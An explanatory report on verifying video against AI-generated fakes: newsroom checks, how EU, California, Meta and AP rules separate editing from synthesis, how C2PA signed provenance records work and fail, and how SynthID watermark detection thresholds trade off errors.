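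An editor would start by looking for the source. A web search for stills from the clip might turn up the original 2019 post, which would disprove the caption. If it did not, the editor would contact the person who posted the clip, ask who filmed it, and ask for the original file and anything else filmed that day. Someone who copied the clip from another account probably cannot describe what happened before and after it, as someone who was there usually can.

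The editor would then check the location by comparing signs, buildings and road layouts with maps, satellite pictures and street-level photographs. Traffic would be a quick clue, because Indonesians drive on the left and Americans drive on the right.

To check the time, the editor could compare the clip with weather records and, if the sun was out, measure the shadows. The length of a shadow on level ground is

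height of the object ÷ tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon

In late December, the sun over Miami rises no higher than about 41° above the horizon, so an upright pole casts a shadow at least 1.15 times its height. In Jakarta, the sun reaches about 73°, and the shortest shadow is about 0.3 times the pole's height. A clip with very short shadows therefore could not have been filmed in Miami at that time of year, even if it is labeled as such.

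Finally, the editor would look for footage of the same event shot by other people. Rini gives an example from 2016, when a reporter accused Donald Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm. The campaign said none of the cameras present had captured any such thing. Journalists then found two videos, from different angles, that showed him doing it.

These checks are more useful against false captions than against a careful forger, who could copy a real street, choose the right weather and generate a second angle. Rini warned of such tailor-made corroboration in 2020. A second video is useful only if its source is independent of the first video's source. If two unrelated people each have a 10% chance of supplying a fake, the chance that both clips are fake is 1%, but it could still be 10% if one person is behind both.

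Newsrooms can also hire forensic specialists, but there are not many. Goodman, Williams and Hendrix (2025) report in *Synthetic Media Policy* that one participant at a meeting of experts in Washington counted roughly half a dozen companies and research firms doing advanced forensic work in the United States, a handful in Italy and fewer in other democracies. Forensic analysis also takes a lot of time and produces a probability, not a definite answer.

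### Fast feeds and lone witnesses

Case-by-case judgement works best when people have time, money and an opponent with a strong reason to look for mistakes. A large lawsuit usually has all three, but many smaller disputes do not. Hiring a forensic expert over a $30 refund, for example, would not be worth the money. Tan and colleagues cite reports of shoppers who allegedly sent AI-altered pictures of rotten or damaged goods to get refunds, and of platforms that could not tell whether AI was involved.

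Judging clips one at a time works even less well for a social media feed. Someone who scrolls past 200 clips a day would need 50 hours to check them all at 15 minutes each. Millions of people may have seen a clip and moved on before a newsroom has traced it.

Supporters of this approach reply that most people don't need to check clips themselves if they know which sources to trust. One newsroom can check a clip for millions of viewers, who can ignore dramatic footage until a source they trust confirms it. Some experts in Goodman and colleagues' report also thought that people's trust in content depends more on its source than on any label.

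That is sensible advice, but it depends on people choosing reliable sources. Rini expects people to accept or reject disputed recordings along party lines. If so, a careful newsroom will persuade mainly those who already trust it. Viewers also have to know that a clip really came from the source it names. Anyone can paste a broadcaster's logo onto a fake, though broadcasters could make this harder by signing their footage.

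Relying on trusted sources is hardest on witnesses who have no institution behind them. Rini notes that video has sometimes let marginalised people confront a public that did not believe them, as with smartphone footage of police violence against Black Americans. When George Floyd died in Minneapolis in May 2020, the police first described his death as a medical incident. Darnella Frazier, who was 17, had filmed an officer kneeling on his neck, and she posted the video herself. People believed it because of what it showed, without needing to know anything about her.

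Today a police department could suggest that such a video was AI-generated. Investigators could probably have confirmed that Frazier's video was real, because other cameras recorded parts of the same event. But a villager who films soldiers killing a neighbour may have the only recording and no contacts at a newspaper, and the country may have no forensic laboratory.

Even the draft rule on deepfakes could disadvantage a lone witness. It would protect her from an opponent who claimed without evidence that her video was a deepfake. But if a wealthy opponent hired an expert who found plausible signs of fabrication, she would have to prove that the video was more likely than not authentic, and according to the committee's note, her own testimony would not ordinarily be enough. She might need her own expert, which a broadcaster could afford much more easily than a bystander.

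## Where editing ends and synthesis begins

A court or newsroom examining one clip can ask whether an edit matters in that case. Anyone writing a general rule has to decide in advance which edits count, and the current rule-makers disagree. The EU's guidelines count blurring a protester's face with software as standard editing, which needs no AI mark, but the Associated Press's photo code forbids its staff to obscure a face with an editing tool.

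### What a phone does before anyone edits

A rule that required footage to be untouched would exclude all digital footage. Most camera sensors record only one colour (red, green or blue) at each point, and software estimates the other two from neighbouring points. About two-thirds of the colour values in an ordinary digital picture are therefore estimates.

When someone takes a photograph, many phones capture several frames in quick succession, line them up and merge them. If the random noise in each frame is independent, averaging N frames reduces it to 1/√N of its original level, so nine frames cut it to a third. Many phones then sharpen the result and use models trained on other pictures to recognise faces and skies and adjust them separately.

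Phones also process video, though they have less time for each frame. To stabilise a clip, a phone typically measures hand shake with its motion sensors, crops the edges of every frame, and shifts and warps the rest to keep the scene steady.

Most of this processing brings the picture closer to what a person on the spot would have seen. But a learned model can add detail that the camera never recorded. In March 2023, a Reddit user blurred a picture of the Moon, displayed it on a computer screen and photographed the screen with a Samsung phone. The resulting photo had crisp detail that the blurred picture lacked. Samsung explained that its software recognises the Moon and enhances it with a learned model. The added detail was at least plausible, since the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth. Faces and number plates vary, so when a model sharpens a stranger's face or a number plate,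 the detail it adds may be wrong.

### Lists, meaning and tools

California uses a fixed list. Under SB 1000, as CalMatters (2026) publishes it, AI companies do not have to mark content that their systems have altered only by "minor modification". The law defines this as eight kinds of change:

- brightness, contrast or colour
- sharpening
- saturation
- file resizing
- scaling
- cropping
- file format conversion
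- removing noise, including background noise in audio

As Morrison Foerster explain, the free checking tools that companies must offer can ignore these changes too.

A programmer can apply this list without knowing what a clip shows. But the list sets no limit on the size of a change. Someone could use an AI editor to crop a police officer out of the frame, or darken afternoon footage until it looks like night, and the editor would not have to record either change. If the same editor erased the officer and filled in the background, it would have to add a disclosure, though in either case viewers wouldn't know he had been there.

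The EU instead considers whether an edit changes the content's meaning. The European Commission's (2026) final guidelines exempt AI from marking if it only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the material or its meaning. An edit loses the exemption once it materially affects the content's "meaning, style or intent". Exempt edits include minor cropping, noise reduction, rescaling a video clip and limited stabilisation. Extreme darkening needs a mark if it changes the message, and removing a person needs one if it changes the substance of the scene.

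This test comes closer to what viewers care about, but it is hard to apply consistently. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed blurring faces, deleting backgrounds and colouring black-and-white video among the changes that needed a mark. The final version in July moved all three to the exempt list. Exempting blurred faces makes sense, because people who film abuses often need to protect witnesses. The exemption for deleted backgrounds is harder to defend, because a speech to a hostile crowd looks different once the crowd is removed, and the guidelines elsewhere require a mark when AI removes people in a way that changes the meaning.

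The company that makes the editing tool also has to apply the test, usually through software that has no information about the event. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) points out that the Code does not say exactly where an edit becomes synthetic, and gives blemish removal and upscaling with a learned model as examples. A cautious company could mark every removal, whether or not it changed the meaning. The result of the EU's test would then depend on which tool somebody used.

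IPTC (2024) publishes source types, which are standard tags that describe how a picture or clip was made. C2PA records use them too. A plain recording is a "digital capture". A picture that a phone merges from several frames is a "computational capture", provided that any AI involved is not generative. Sharpening and noise reduction count as algorithmic alteration if the main content stays the same. If a generative model fills in part of a picture, the picture is "Edited using Generative AI".

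In *C2PA Investigations*, the software developer Tim Bray (2025) looked at these tags in still pictures. He reports that Google's Pixel 10 phone tags ordinary photographs as computational captures and that the user cannot turn this off. A picture edited with Magic Eraser, the phone's tool for removing objects, apparently gets the tag for generative editing.

Software can apply such tags automatically, but they reveal little about how much an edit matters. Painting over a bystander by hand is tagged as a human edit, while producing the same picture with a generative tool is tagged as an AI edit. Erasing a speck of dust and replacing a politician's face can get the same AI tag. The tags can also overstate the role of AI. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) defines one tag to mean that a model created the whole file, but one of its worked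 examples applies that tag to an AI enhancement of an existing file.

AP's photo code has a simpler rule: "no element should be digitally added to or subtracted from any photograph". Photographers may crop, adjust tones modestly and remove marks left by sensor dust. In August 2023, AP published standards that also forbid staff to use generative AI to add or remove elements in photos, video or audio. AP can enforce strict rules because it employs or pays the people bound by them and can dismiss them for violations. In its guidelines, the EU borrows a little from this tradition by assessing edits to the background of journalistic images partly against standard editorial practice.

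### How Meta changed its label

In May 2024, Meta began putting "Made with AI" on posts if the file contained a standard sign of AI use or the uploader disclosed it. Photographers soon complained that the label was appearing on real pictures they had only retouched. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found it on one of his own and suspected that a change to Adobe's cropping tool was responsible. Because the label could depend on the tool used, removing a speck with one of Photoshop's generative tools could trigger it.

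The metadata may have been accurate in many of these cases, because a generative model had changed some pixels. But "Made with AI" suggested to viewers that the whole scene was invented. Meta acknowledged that the labels did not always match people's expectations, and in July 2024 it changed the wording to "AI info". In September it moved the label into the post's menu for content that AI had only edited, and kept it on the post for content that AI had generated.

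Meta still separates the two in this way, which spares photographers a misleading notice but also hides serious edits. Its separate disclosure rule for uploaders also covers alterations made without AI. Taken literally, the rule would cover every realistic video stabilised by a phone.

### One clip, five tests

Suppose a woman films a protest on her phone, including a speech by one of the organisers. The phone stabilises the video as she records it. A news site then uses AI to upscale the clip from high definition to 4K, remove a bystander, and dub the speech into English in an imitation of the organiser's voice.

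| Test | Stabilised | Upscaled by AI | Bystander removed | Dubbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: does the file need a mark? | No, if limited | Probably not | No clear answer | Yes |
| California: does the file need a mark? | Only if generative AI does it | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| IPTC: which source type fits? | Algorithmically altered | No clear answer | Edited using generative AI | Edited using generative AI |
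| Meta: must the uploader disclose it? | No clear answer | No clear answer | Yes | Yes |
| AP: may its staff do it? | No clear answer | No clear answer | No | No |

Upscaling high-definition footage to 4K quadruples the number of pixels, so three-quarters of the pixels in each frame are new. Removing a bystander might alter only 2% of the frame. A rule based on the share of altered pixels would therefore treat upscaling as far more serious than removing the bystander, although the removal is usually the more serious change.

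Upscaling the faces in a clip usually matters little, but it matters a great deal if the clip later becomes evidence about which officer struck a protester, because the model may have invented the features a witness relies on. California's list includes "scaling" without saying whether it covers software that invents detail. The EU's exemption for rescaling leaves the same doubt, though an invented face could count as a change of meaning.

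Whether removing the bystander changes the meaning depends on what he was doing. A man eating an ice cream adds little to footage of a protest, but a man throwing a stone may be the most important person in it. The European Commission gives the removal of a passer-by as an example of an edit that may be too minor to create a deepfake. It also warns that substantial AI editing of the background in journalistic images may mislead people. The news site might therefore have to label the clip if it removed the man throwing the stone, but not if it removed the man eating the ice cream.

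The line between editing and synthesis is clearest for dubbing, which is slightly odd, because an honest dub may mislead people less than a careless subtitle. The EU requires a mark on realistic speech in a specific person's voice but exempts AI translations of text. If the AI mistranslates the organiser's call for calm as a call for violence, only the dubbed version needs a mark. The difference is still defensible, because a dub replaces the original voice, while subtitles leave it audible, so someone who speaks the language can correct them.

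### A yes-or-no label or a description

People can take in a yes-or-no label while scrolling, and it is fairly easy to enforce because a regulator only has to check whether it is there. But the label needs a threshold, and Meta's experience shows how badly a low one can work.

Suppose 1,000 clips contain some sign of AI use. AI cleaned up 900, added, removed or replaced something important in 40, and generated the other 60 entirely. A label for any use of AI would appear on all 1,000, though nine in ten would show what the camera recorded. A label for wholly generated video would appear on 60 and miss the 40 altered clips. The ideal label would appear only on the 40 altered and 60 generated clips, but software would have to distinguish the 40 from the 900 that were cleaned up, and both groups may carry the same tag for generative editing.

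Becker worried that viewers would assume unlabelled clips were authentic, and also warned the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that visible labels make content look suspect, whether or not the suspicion is warranted.

The alternative is to describe what people and programs did to the clip and let each viewer decide what matters. C2PA already has a format for this. In one of its examples, the record shows that AI replaced a speaker's face between 32.5 and 47 seconds, inside a box 30% of the frame's width and 45% of its height. A video player could outline that area, about an eighth of the picture, while the clip runs. For the protest clip, the record could show where and when the bystander disappeared and that AI had replaced the soundtrack. A court could then worry about the upscaling while a casual viewer ignored it, without anyone having to agree on where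 editing ends and synthesis begins.

How fully an edit is described depends on the software that writes the description. C2PA recommends recording the altered area but lets programs leave it out, because some editing tools do not work in clearly defined regions. WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people document abuses on video, told Becker that even a crop breaks the link between a signed record and its file. It asked California to require AI systems to add an updated record, linked to the original, after each minor modification. The enacted law does not include that requirement.

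Ordinary viewers may not get much from a full description either. The record Bray found in one of his own photographs lists a rotated crop and a sharpness setting of 52. Platforms would have to summarise such records, and they struggle with much simpler ones. According to IPTC (2026), a March 2026 study by the publication Indicator found that Pinterest recognised the AI tag in OpenAI's files but not in Google's, which use a more complex version of C2PA. Any summary also brings back the original problem, because the platform has to choose which edits to mention.

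Still, a full record in the file lets people correct a bad choice later, whereas nobody can recover the details from a bare "AI" label. It is probably better to keep that record in the file and show a short notice only when someone has added, removed or replaced people, objects or speech. The EU's free icon is a small step towards this. DLA Piper notes that deployers can add a word to show whether AI generated or modified the content, but they don't have to.

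Researchers could test whether a rule based on meaning is workable by giving several hundred edited clips to reviewers who work separately and asking whether each edit changed what the clip shows. If the reviewers mostly agreed, regulators could reasonably hold companies to the EU's test. If they often disagreed about cases like the bystander, a fixed list such as California's would be fairer to the companies that have to comply, although it would need limits on cropping, colour changes and AI upscaling. To choose between a label and a description, researchers could show one group of viewers an "AI" label and another a one-line account of the edit, then ask both what happened in front of the camera. A description is worth the extra trouble only if the second group answers more accurately.

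## Whether signed records survive from camera to viewer

A full record of a clip's edits is useful only if it reaches the viewer and the viewer can tell that nobody has rewritten it. C2PA's design is good at exposing changes to a record, but almost any program that handles the clip between the camera and the screen can drop the record, often by accident.

### Hashes, keys and certificates

A hash is a short number that software calculates from a file. A crude hash might add up all the digits in the file, but a forger could raise one digit, lower another and keep the same total. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same cryptographic hash. SHA-256, the shortest hash that C2PA permits, has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash.

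A forger can edit a clip and calculate a new hash for it, so the signer seals the original hash using a pair of large numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives everyone the public key.

Small numbers are enough to show how this works in RSA, one of the signature methods that C2PA permits. Suppose the hash of a clip is 4, the camera's private key is 7, the public key is 3, and both keys work with the number 33. The camera raises the hash to the power of the private key, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder as its signature:

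4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16, so the signature is 16

The checking software does the same to the signature with the public key:

16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4, so the camera signed the hash 4

If somebody has altered the clip and its hash is now 5, the two numbers don't match. To sign the new hash, the forger would need the private key. Working it out from 3 and 33 means splitting 33 into 3 × 11, which is easy, but C2PA requires a number of at least 2,048 bits, or about 617 digits. No publicly known method can split a well-chosen number of that size in a practical amount of time. (Real RSA signatures also add random padding.)

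A public key shows that the holder of the matching private key signed the file, but not who that holder is. A certificate links the key to a company or product. A certificate authority issues the certificate and signs it with its own key, which a higher authority may certify in turn, forming a chain. C2PA (2025) uses X.509 certificates, the same format that websites use for HTTPS. The trust list contains the authorities where a chain may end. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, every checking tool that C2PA approves must consult the list.

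### One clip from capture to upload

Suppose a camera operator for an Indonesian broadcaster films a minute of flooding in Jakarta with a camera that holds its private key in a protected chip. The camera calculates a hash of the file, leaving out the part where the record will go, because a record cannot contain a hash of itself.

The camera then writes a set of statements, which C2PA (2026) calls assertions in version 2.3 of its specification. They might include the camera model, the time, the location and the hash of the footage. The camera hashes each assertion, lists those hashes in a document called a claim, signs the claim and attaches everything to the file. If somebody later changes the location, that assertion's hash will no longer match the one in the signed claim.

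The signer does not vouch for everything in the record. C2PA separates assertions that the signer makes from those its software has only gathered from elsewhere, such as text a person typed. If the operator types "Miami" into a description field, the record can still have a valid signature, but the signer has not confirmed that the clip shows Miami. A viewer who sees both kinds of information under one badge could easily miss the difference.

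Back at the office, a producer trims the clip to 20 seconds in an editing program that supports C2PA. The program checks the camera's record and copies it into the new file with the result of the check. It then adds an entry for the producer's trim, hashes the shorter clip, and signs the new entry with its own key.

When somebody opens the trimmed clip, the checking software:

1. finds the newest entry in the record;
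2. uses the signer's public key to test the signature;
3. follows the certificate up to an authority on the trust list, and looks for any sign that the authority has revoked it;
4. hashes the clip and compares the result with the signed hash.

C2PA calls a record "valid" if nobody has changed it since signing, and "trusted" if the signer's certificate also traces back to one on the trust list. Anyone can make their own certificate with free software, so a record that is valid but not trusted may be very weak evidence of where a clip came from.

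The viewer's software cannot recheck the camera's hash, because the camera hashed 60 seconds of footage and the viewer has only 20. C2PA acknowledges this in its explainer for version 2.4. The viewer has to rely on the editing program's report that the camera's record was good when the producer imported the clip. Newsrooms have good reason to keep their original files, because an investigator could use them to test that report.

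A later signature can also hide a gap in the record. If someone crops a clip in a program that does not support C2PA, the old hash no longer matches. But if the producer then re-exports the cropped clip from a program that does support it, the new file gets a valid signature. According to C2PA's explainer, the new signer implicitly vouches for the crop. That may be reasonable for a broadcaster with strict editing standards, but it means a viewer's trust depends largely on who signed last.

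The producer finally uploads the clip to a platform, which re-encodes it to save space. This changes almost every byte of the file, even though the picture looks nearly the same, so the hash check fails again. The platform can solve this by checking the record on arrival and signing a new entry for the re-encoded version. If it discards the record instead, viewers can't tell the clip from one that was never signed.

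### What a valid signature proves

Suppose the platform does sign a new entry, and the clip reaches a viewer with a record that is both valid and trusted.

| Question about the clip | What the viewer can conclude |
|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the file since the last signature? | No |
| Who signed it? | The company or product on the certificate, unless somebody misused its key |
| When did the camera film it? | No later than the time-stamp from an outside authority, if there is one |
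| What did editors do to it? | Whatever their software reported |
| Did the camera film a real event? | Unknown |
| Is the caption true? | Unknown, though the recorded time or place may contradict it |

A signed record does not always reliably show when footage was filmed. A camera with an internet connection can get a signed time-stamp from an outside authority, which proves that the record existed by then. Without a connection, the camera can only record the time on its own clock, which may be wrong. Software can add an outside time-stamp later, but this proves only that the record existed by that later time. Even a late time-stamp can expose old footage that somebody presents as new, as long as the old record is still attached.

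Forgers can get a real camera signature on a fake scene without breaking the cryptography, by playing a generated clip on a good screen and filming it with a signing camera. Every statement in the resulting record could be accurate, because a camera did film that screen at that time and place. A depth sensor can help by detecting that the filmed surface is flat, and Sony has used depth data in this way for still photographs. But when a camera films floodwater from a distant rooftop, the sensor may have little depth to measure. Signing therefore makes forgery slower and more expensive, which should deter casual forgers more than determined ones.

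An attacker can also use a truthful record to discredit real footage. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, describes an attacker who uses an AI editing tool to change one insignificant patch of a real photograph. The tool correctly signs the result as AI-edited. If a checker shows only an "AI" notice, the attacker can tell people the scene was fake. Young and colleagues recommend showing which area changed, with a small copy of the original where possible, so viewers can see how little the edit mattered.

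### Relying on the maker of the device

A signature is also only as reliable as the device that made it. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional camera without an internet connection cannot produce a high-confidence record unless its hardware has a secure area for signing. The owner of the device may be the forger, and on most personal computers the owner can replace or alter any program, including the one that writes the record. A security chip can stop someone from copying the private key, but it does much less to stop an altered program from using the key to sign a false statement.

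Phones are easier to secure than cameras. Android and iOS can detect when an owner has removed built-in restrictions, and can prove to an outside service that the expected signing software is running. Young and colleagues distinguish expensive cameras, which may have a secure chip, from cheap ones.

Microsoft helped found C2PA and sells cloud services, so it has a commercial interest in the study's argument for signing in data centres. The technical reasoning still seems sound, but signing there is of limited help to anyone with real footage, because a data centre can confirm that an AI model running on its servers generated a clip, but not that a camera filmed a real flood.

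In 2025, Nikon suspended the picture-signing feature on its Z6 III camera and revoked certificates because of a flaw in how the camera signed pictures. imgkey, a website that follows the adoption of C2PA, attributes the flaw to the camera's firmware, the software built into it. No photographer could have found the problem by inspecting a signature, because a faulty camera can sign something it should not and still produce a mathematically valid signature.

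Revoking certificates stops people from relying on bad signatures, but honest users lose good ones too. Suppose a camera model has signed 10,000 real clips and a flaw has let forgers sign ten fakes. Checkers will accept the fakes unless the maker revokes the certificates, but then the owners of the real clips may lose their proof. Time-stamps can limit the damage when a thief steals a key on a known date, because signatures from before the theft are still reliable. They help much less if the firmware was faulty from the day the camera went on sale.

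Revocation also works only if somebody discovers the flaw and checking tools are updated. Young and colleagues describe a forger who signs a generated image with a certificate stolen from someone's device and adds a statement that a camera took it. Once the victim reports the theft, a checker with an up-to-date list of revoked certificates can warn viewers, but the fake may pass before then.

C2PA's conformance programme, launched in 2025, is meant to keep weak products off the list. It covers products that sign files, products that check them, and certificate authorities. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, applicants must sign a legal agreement and describe how their products create, store and protect keys. Each certificate records one of two assurance levels, and an individual device can have a lower level than the maximum for its model. C2PA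 says a product may also have to supply evidence from its own hardware before it gets a certificate.

The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares the programme with Wi-Fi and Bluetooth certification. The comparison works for compatibility but less well for security. The owner of a bad router soon notices the fault, but a camera that signs forgeries may work perfectly for its owner and harm only the people who believe the footage. Makers also supply much of the evidence about their own products. Independent teams who bought the cameras and tried to make them sign fakes would test them more rigorously, and Young and colleagues want C2PA to promote intensive testing of this kind.

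### Finding a record that has gone missing

If a clip has lost its record, software may still be able to find a copy. The broadcaster could give the flood clip a watermark containing a unique number and store the record in an online database under that number. Software that detects the watermark can then look up the record. A fingerprint can also be used to find the stored record. C2PA calls a record that can be recovered in these ways a "durable" Content Credential.

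Young and colleagues worked out what a checker could conclude from combinations of the three methods. They assumed that a company had signed the file online, added a watermark, stored a fingerprint and linked all three in its databases. They then listed what might happen to each. For example, the record could be missing, or the watermark could lead to a record whose hash does not match.

Young and colleagues found 60 combinations, of which 20 justified high confidence that the file was an exact copy of the one the company signed. In all 20, either the attached record is valid and its hash matches the file, or a watermark leads to a stored record whose hash matches the file. These are counts of logical possibilities, so a checker would not necessarily reach high confidence for a third of real clips. Young and colleagues expect most files to yield no usable result until C2PA is more widespread.

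Here is how their scheme would apply to the flood clip, assuming that the broadcaster used all three methods.

| What happened to the clip | What the checker finds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed it | Attached record, matching hash | High |
| Someone removed only the record | Watermark, stored record, matching hash | High |
| A platform re-encoded it and dropped the record | Watermark, stored record, different hash | Low |
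| It also lost its watermark | Possible fingerprint match | Lowest |
| It lost every link to the record | Nothing | None |

The third row matters most for social media. A watermark may survive re-encoding, but the hash in the stored record will not match the new file, so a check can show only that the clip appears to come from the broadcaster's original and may have been altered since. Fingerprints have a similar weakness, because a small edit, perhaps to one word on a protester's placard, can change a clip's meaning without changing its fingerprint. Two different clips can also share a fingerprint, so Young and colleagues want a person to review possible matches.

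Young and colleagues advise the makers of public checking tools to consider showing only high-confidence results and leaving the rest to forensic investigators. This would protect viewers from misleading matches, but it would hide the recovered record of any clip that a platform had re-encoded without signing it again. A notice such as "resembles a clip this broadcaster signed on 3 March", with a link to the original, would let viewers compare the two. Young and colleagues allow this, provided that tools clearly distinguish weaker results from stronger ones.

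Unsigned metadata is a poor substitute for a lost signed record. Most cameras write the date and time into a file in a format called Exif, which anyone can edit in seconds. Young and colleagues warn that California's rule may lead platforms to display such data, because the rule covers any widely adopted standard, even one without signatures. A viewer could then see a false date presented as provenance.

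Young and colleagues expect governments and other sophisticated attackers to be able to defeat all three methods, even when they are combined. They also argue that a signature on the original file is the only trustworthy protection against a claim that real footage is fake. That goes too far, since footage from other cameras can also rebut such a claim, as it could have for Darnella Frazier's video. Their argument is closer to true when only one recording exists.

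### Who signs video in 2026

Signing reached still photography first. Leica's M11-P had it in October 2023, and Canon, Nikon and Sony followed. Sony's PXW-Z300, released in 2025, was the first camcorder to support C2PA, and Sony has since added video signing to some of its mirrorless and cinema cameras. Google's Pixel 10, released the same year as the camcorder, signs ordinary photographs. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* credits the phone with putting provenance "in the hands of millions of people". Phones matter more than professional cameras for eyewitness footage because few eyewitnesses carry a camcorder.

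Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification added support for live video. A broadcaster cannot hash a whole live programme until it ends, so its software protects the stream in short segments as it goes out.

The most widely quoted adoption figure is hard to interpret. C2PA (2026) announced in February that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had "live applications" of Content Credentials. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, gives 6,000 as its total membership and does not say that every member has a working product, so the figure is safer to read as a measure of interest. A better measure of adoption would be the share of new footage that reaches viewers with a valid camera signature.

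Broadcasters discussed their progress at the Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union's Media Provenance Summit in Tokyo on 13 October 2026. *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, by the Japanese technology writer Nobuyoshi Kodera (小寺, 2026), describes their aim as "glass to glass", meaning a record that lasts from the camera's lens to the viewer's eye. They are a long way from this. More of the still photographs they receive now have C2PA records, but not all news video comes from cameras that sign their footage. Adobe Premiere supports C2PA, but specialised news-editing programs do not. Broadcasters would also have to update the systems that store, play out and encode their footage, and Japanese broadcasters cannot yet send the records over the air with the programme.

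Small losses add up, as they do with platforms' labels. If clips pass through six systems that each preserve 90% of records, only about 53% of records arrive intact, and if any one of the systems always drops the record, none arrive. Kodera advises broadcasters to check what their content management systems keep, require C2PA support when they buy equipment, and measure how many records survive. Measuring survival should come early because it would show which system to replace first.

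Some parts of the chain from camera to viewer already work together. Sony's cloud service for media companies can display the C2PA data in a file, and Sony and Reuters have jointly demonstrated a way to get live footage to editors almost immediately. The demonstration suggests that signing need not delay breaking news, though it does not show how the system would perform on a busy news day.

Like Mosseri, Kodera thinks signatures are now more useful for proving that footage is real than for exposing fakes. His example is Ukraine's public broadcaster, which has had to work out the real aim of the wartime disinformation it faced and decide how to respond, while AI-made fakes spread in the country.

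If a broadcaster in that position signed everything it published, a forged report with its logo would lack the right signature. And if officials in Moscow dismissed its footage of a missile strike as AI-generated, foreign newsrooms could use the signature to confirm that the broadcaster had published that exact file. They would still have to trust its account of where the footage came from, unless the camera's own record had survived too. Signing would not help people who saw the forgery in a chat group and never checked for a signature.

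### When a missing signature means something

In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials. It does not want unsigned media to be universally less trusted, but it may not be able to prevent that. Young and colleagues expect people to become more sceptical of unsigned content as signed content spreads, and the World Privacy Forum notes that the absence of C2PA data can itself count against a file.

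How suspicious a viewer should be depends on how often real and fake clips arrive without a valid signature:

change in the odds that a clip is fake = share of fakes that arrive unsigned ÷ share of real clips that arrive unsigned

Suppose forgers never obtain valid signatures, and a viewer thinks a clip has a 10% chance of being fake before noticing that it has no signature.

| Share of real clips that arrive signed | Change in the odds | Chance that an unsigned clip is fake |
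|---|---|---|
| 5% | × 1.05 | 10% |
| 50% | × 2 | 18% |
| 90% | × 10 | 53% |
| 99% | × 100 | 92% |

Which row applies depends on where the clip supposedly came from. If a broadcaster signs everything and 99% of its records survive on its own website, an unsigned clip presented there as the broadcaster's is very suspicious. On a platform that strips records, the missing signature is hardly any reason for extra suspicion, because the broadcaster's real clips are unsigned there too. For eyewitness footage, a missing signature means very little because most of it still comes from devices that don't sign.

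The average share of real footage that arrives signed could also hide serious unfairness. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 real clips come from new phones and 99% of them arrive signed, while the other 100 come from old phones and only 20% arrive signed. Overall, 91% of real clips would arrive signed, but 80 of the 89 unsigned clips would come from old phones. A rule that treated unsigned clips as suspect would mainly affect people who could not afford a newer phone, as well as those who had removed a record to protect a witness.

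Researchers could test whether a rule treating unsigned footage as suspect would ever be justified. They would collect several thousand real clips that people in many countries had filmed on their own phones, and send them through ordinary messaging apps, newsrooms and platforms. They would then count how many reached a viewer with a valid signature, separately for each type of phone, country and route. Another team would try to get valid camera signatures on generated clips by filming screens, altering phones and using stolen keys. If half of these fakes succeeded, the changes in the table would shrink by half, and a missing signature would no longer count against a clip wherever only half of real clips arrived signed. The rule would be defensible only if few fakes got valid signatures and nearly all real clips arrived signed in every large group of users, including those with old phones.

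## Whether watermarks and detectors can identify synthetic video

Most real footage still reaches viewers unsigned, so a missing signature rarely helps anyone spot a fake. Software can instead check the picture itself for a watermark, and detectors can look for other signs of AI.

### How SynthID marks a picture

Google's watermark, SynthID, uses two neural networks, which Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) describe in *SynthID-Image*. An encoder very slightly changes the pixels of a finished picture. A decoder can then score any picture without comparing it to the original, and the score should be high only if the watermark is there.

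Google trains the encoder and decoder together on marked and unmarked pictures, many of which it first crops, compresses or edits in other common ways. Training adjusts both networks so that the decoder gets better at telling the two groups apart, and it limits how much the encoder can change a picture so that the mark stays invisible. To check this, team members compare an original with its marked copy and guess which is which. The team wants these guesses to be right 40% to 60% of the time, which is close to chance.

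A stronger watermark survives more editing but is easier to see, and a longer hidden message is harder to recover intact. Some pictures are difficult to watermark, such as a sketch with few lines or an image that is nearly all one colour.

Google applies the system to video frames as well as still pictures. The encoder works on the finished picture, so it can mark the output of any generator, including ones Google has not built yet. Google can improve the decoder later, but it cannot strengthen the marks in files already online.

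### Where to set the threshold

Editing damages marks, so a decoder has to accept an imperfect match. Suppose a company hides the same 48-bit code in every clip it generates. In an unmarked clip, the decoder still reads 48 bits, but they are arbitrary. If each one is independent and equally likely to be right or wrong, about 24 will match the code by luck. The company decides to treat a clip as marked if at least 41 match. There are 87,825,941 ways to match 41 or more positions, out of 2⁴⁸ possible readings, so the chance that an unmarked clip passes is

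87,825,941 ÷ 281,474,976,710,656 ≈ 3 in 10 million

The table shows what happens if the company moves the threshold. The last two columns assume that editing flips each bit of a marked clip independently, with a probability of 10% or 20%.

| Matches required | Unmarked clips that pass | Marked clips that pass, 10% of bits damaged | Marked clips that pass, 20% of bits damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1 in 2,800 | Over 99.9% | 85% |
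| 41 | 3 in 10 million | 90% | 23% |
| 46 | 4 in a trillion | 13% | 0.2% |

A platform that checks a billion unmarked clips would wrongly flag about 300 of them with the middle rule and about 360,000 with the loosest.

These figures depend heavily on the bits being independent, and Gowal and colleagues warn that real bits usually don't behave like fair coin flips. If the 48 bits came in 16 groups of three that always agreed with each other, about one unmarked clip in 480 would pass the 41-match rule, thousands of times more than if the bits were independent.

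Google therefore measures false alarms instead of assuming a probability for each bit. Its researchers run the decoder on unmarked pictures and count how many score at least as high as the picture they are checking. If k out of n do, they put the chance of a false alarm at (k + 1) ÷ (n + 1). With 999 unmarked pictures, the lowest chance they can report is 1 in 1,000. To report 3 in 10 million, they would need more than three million pictures. SynthID also tests for the mark separately from reading any hidden message, so the 48-bit rule is an illustration of the principle, not Google's method.

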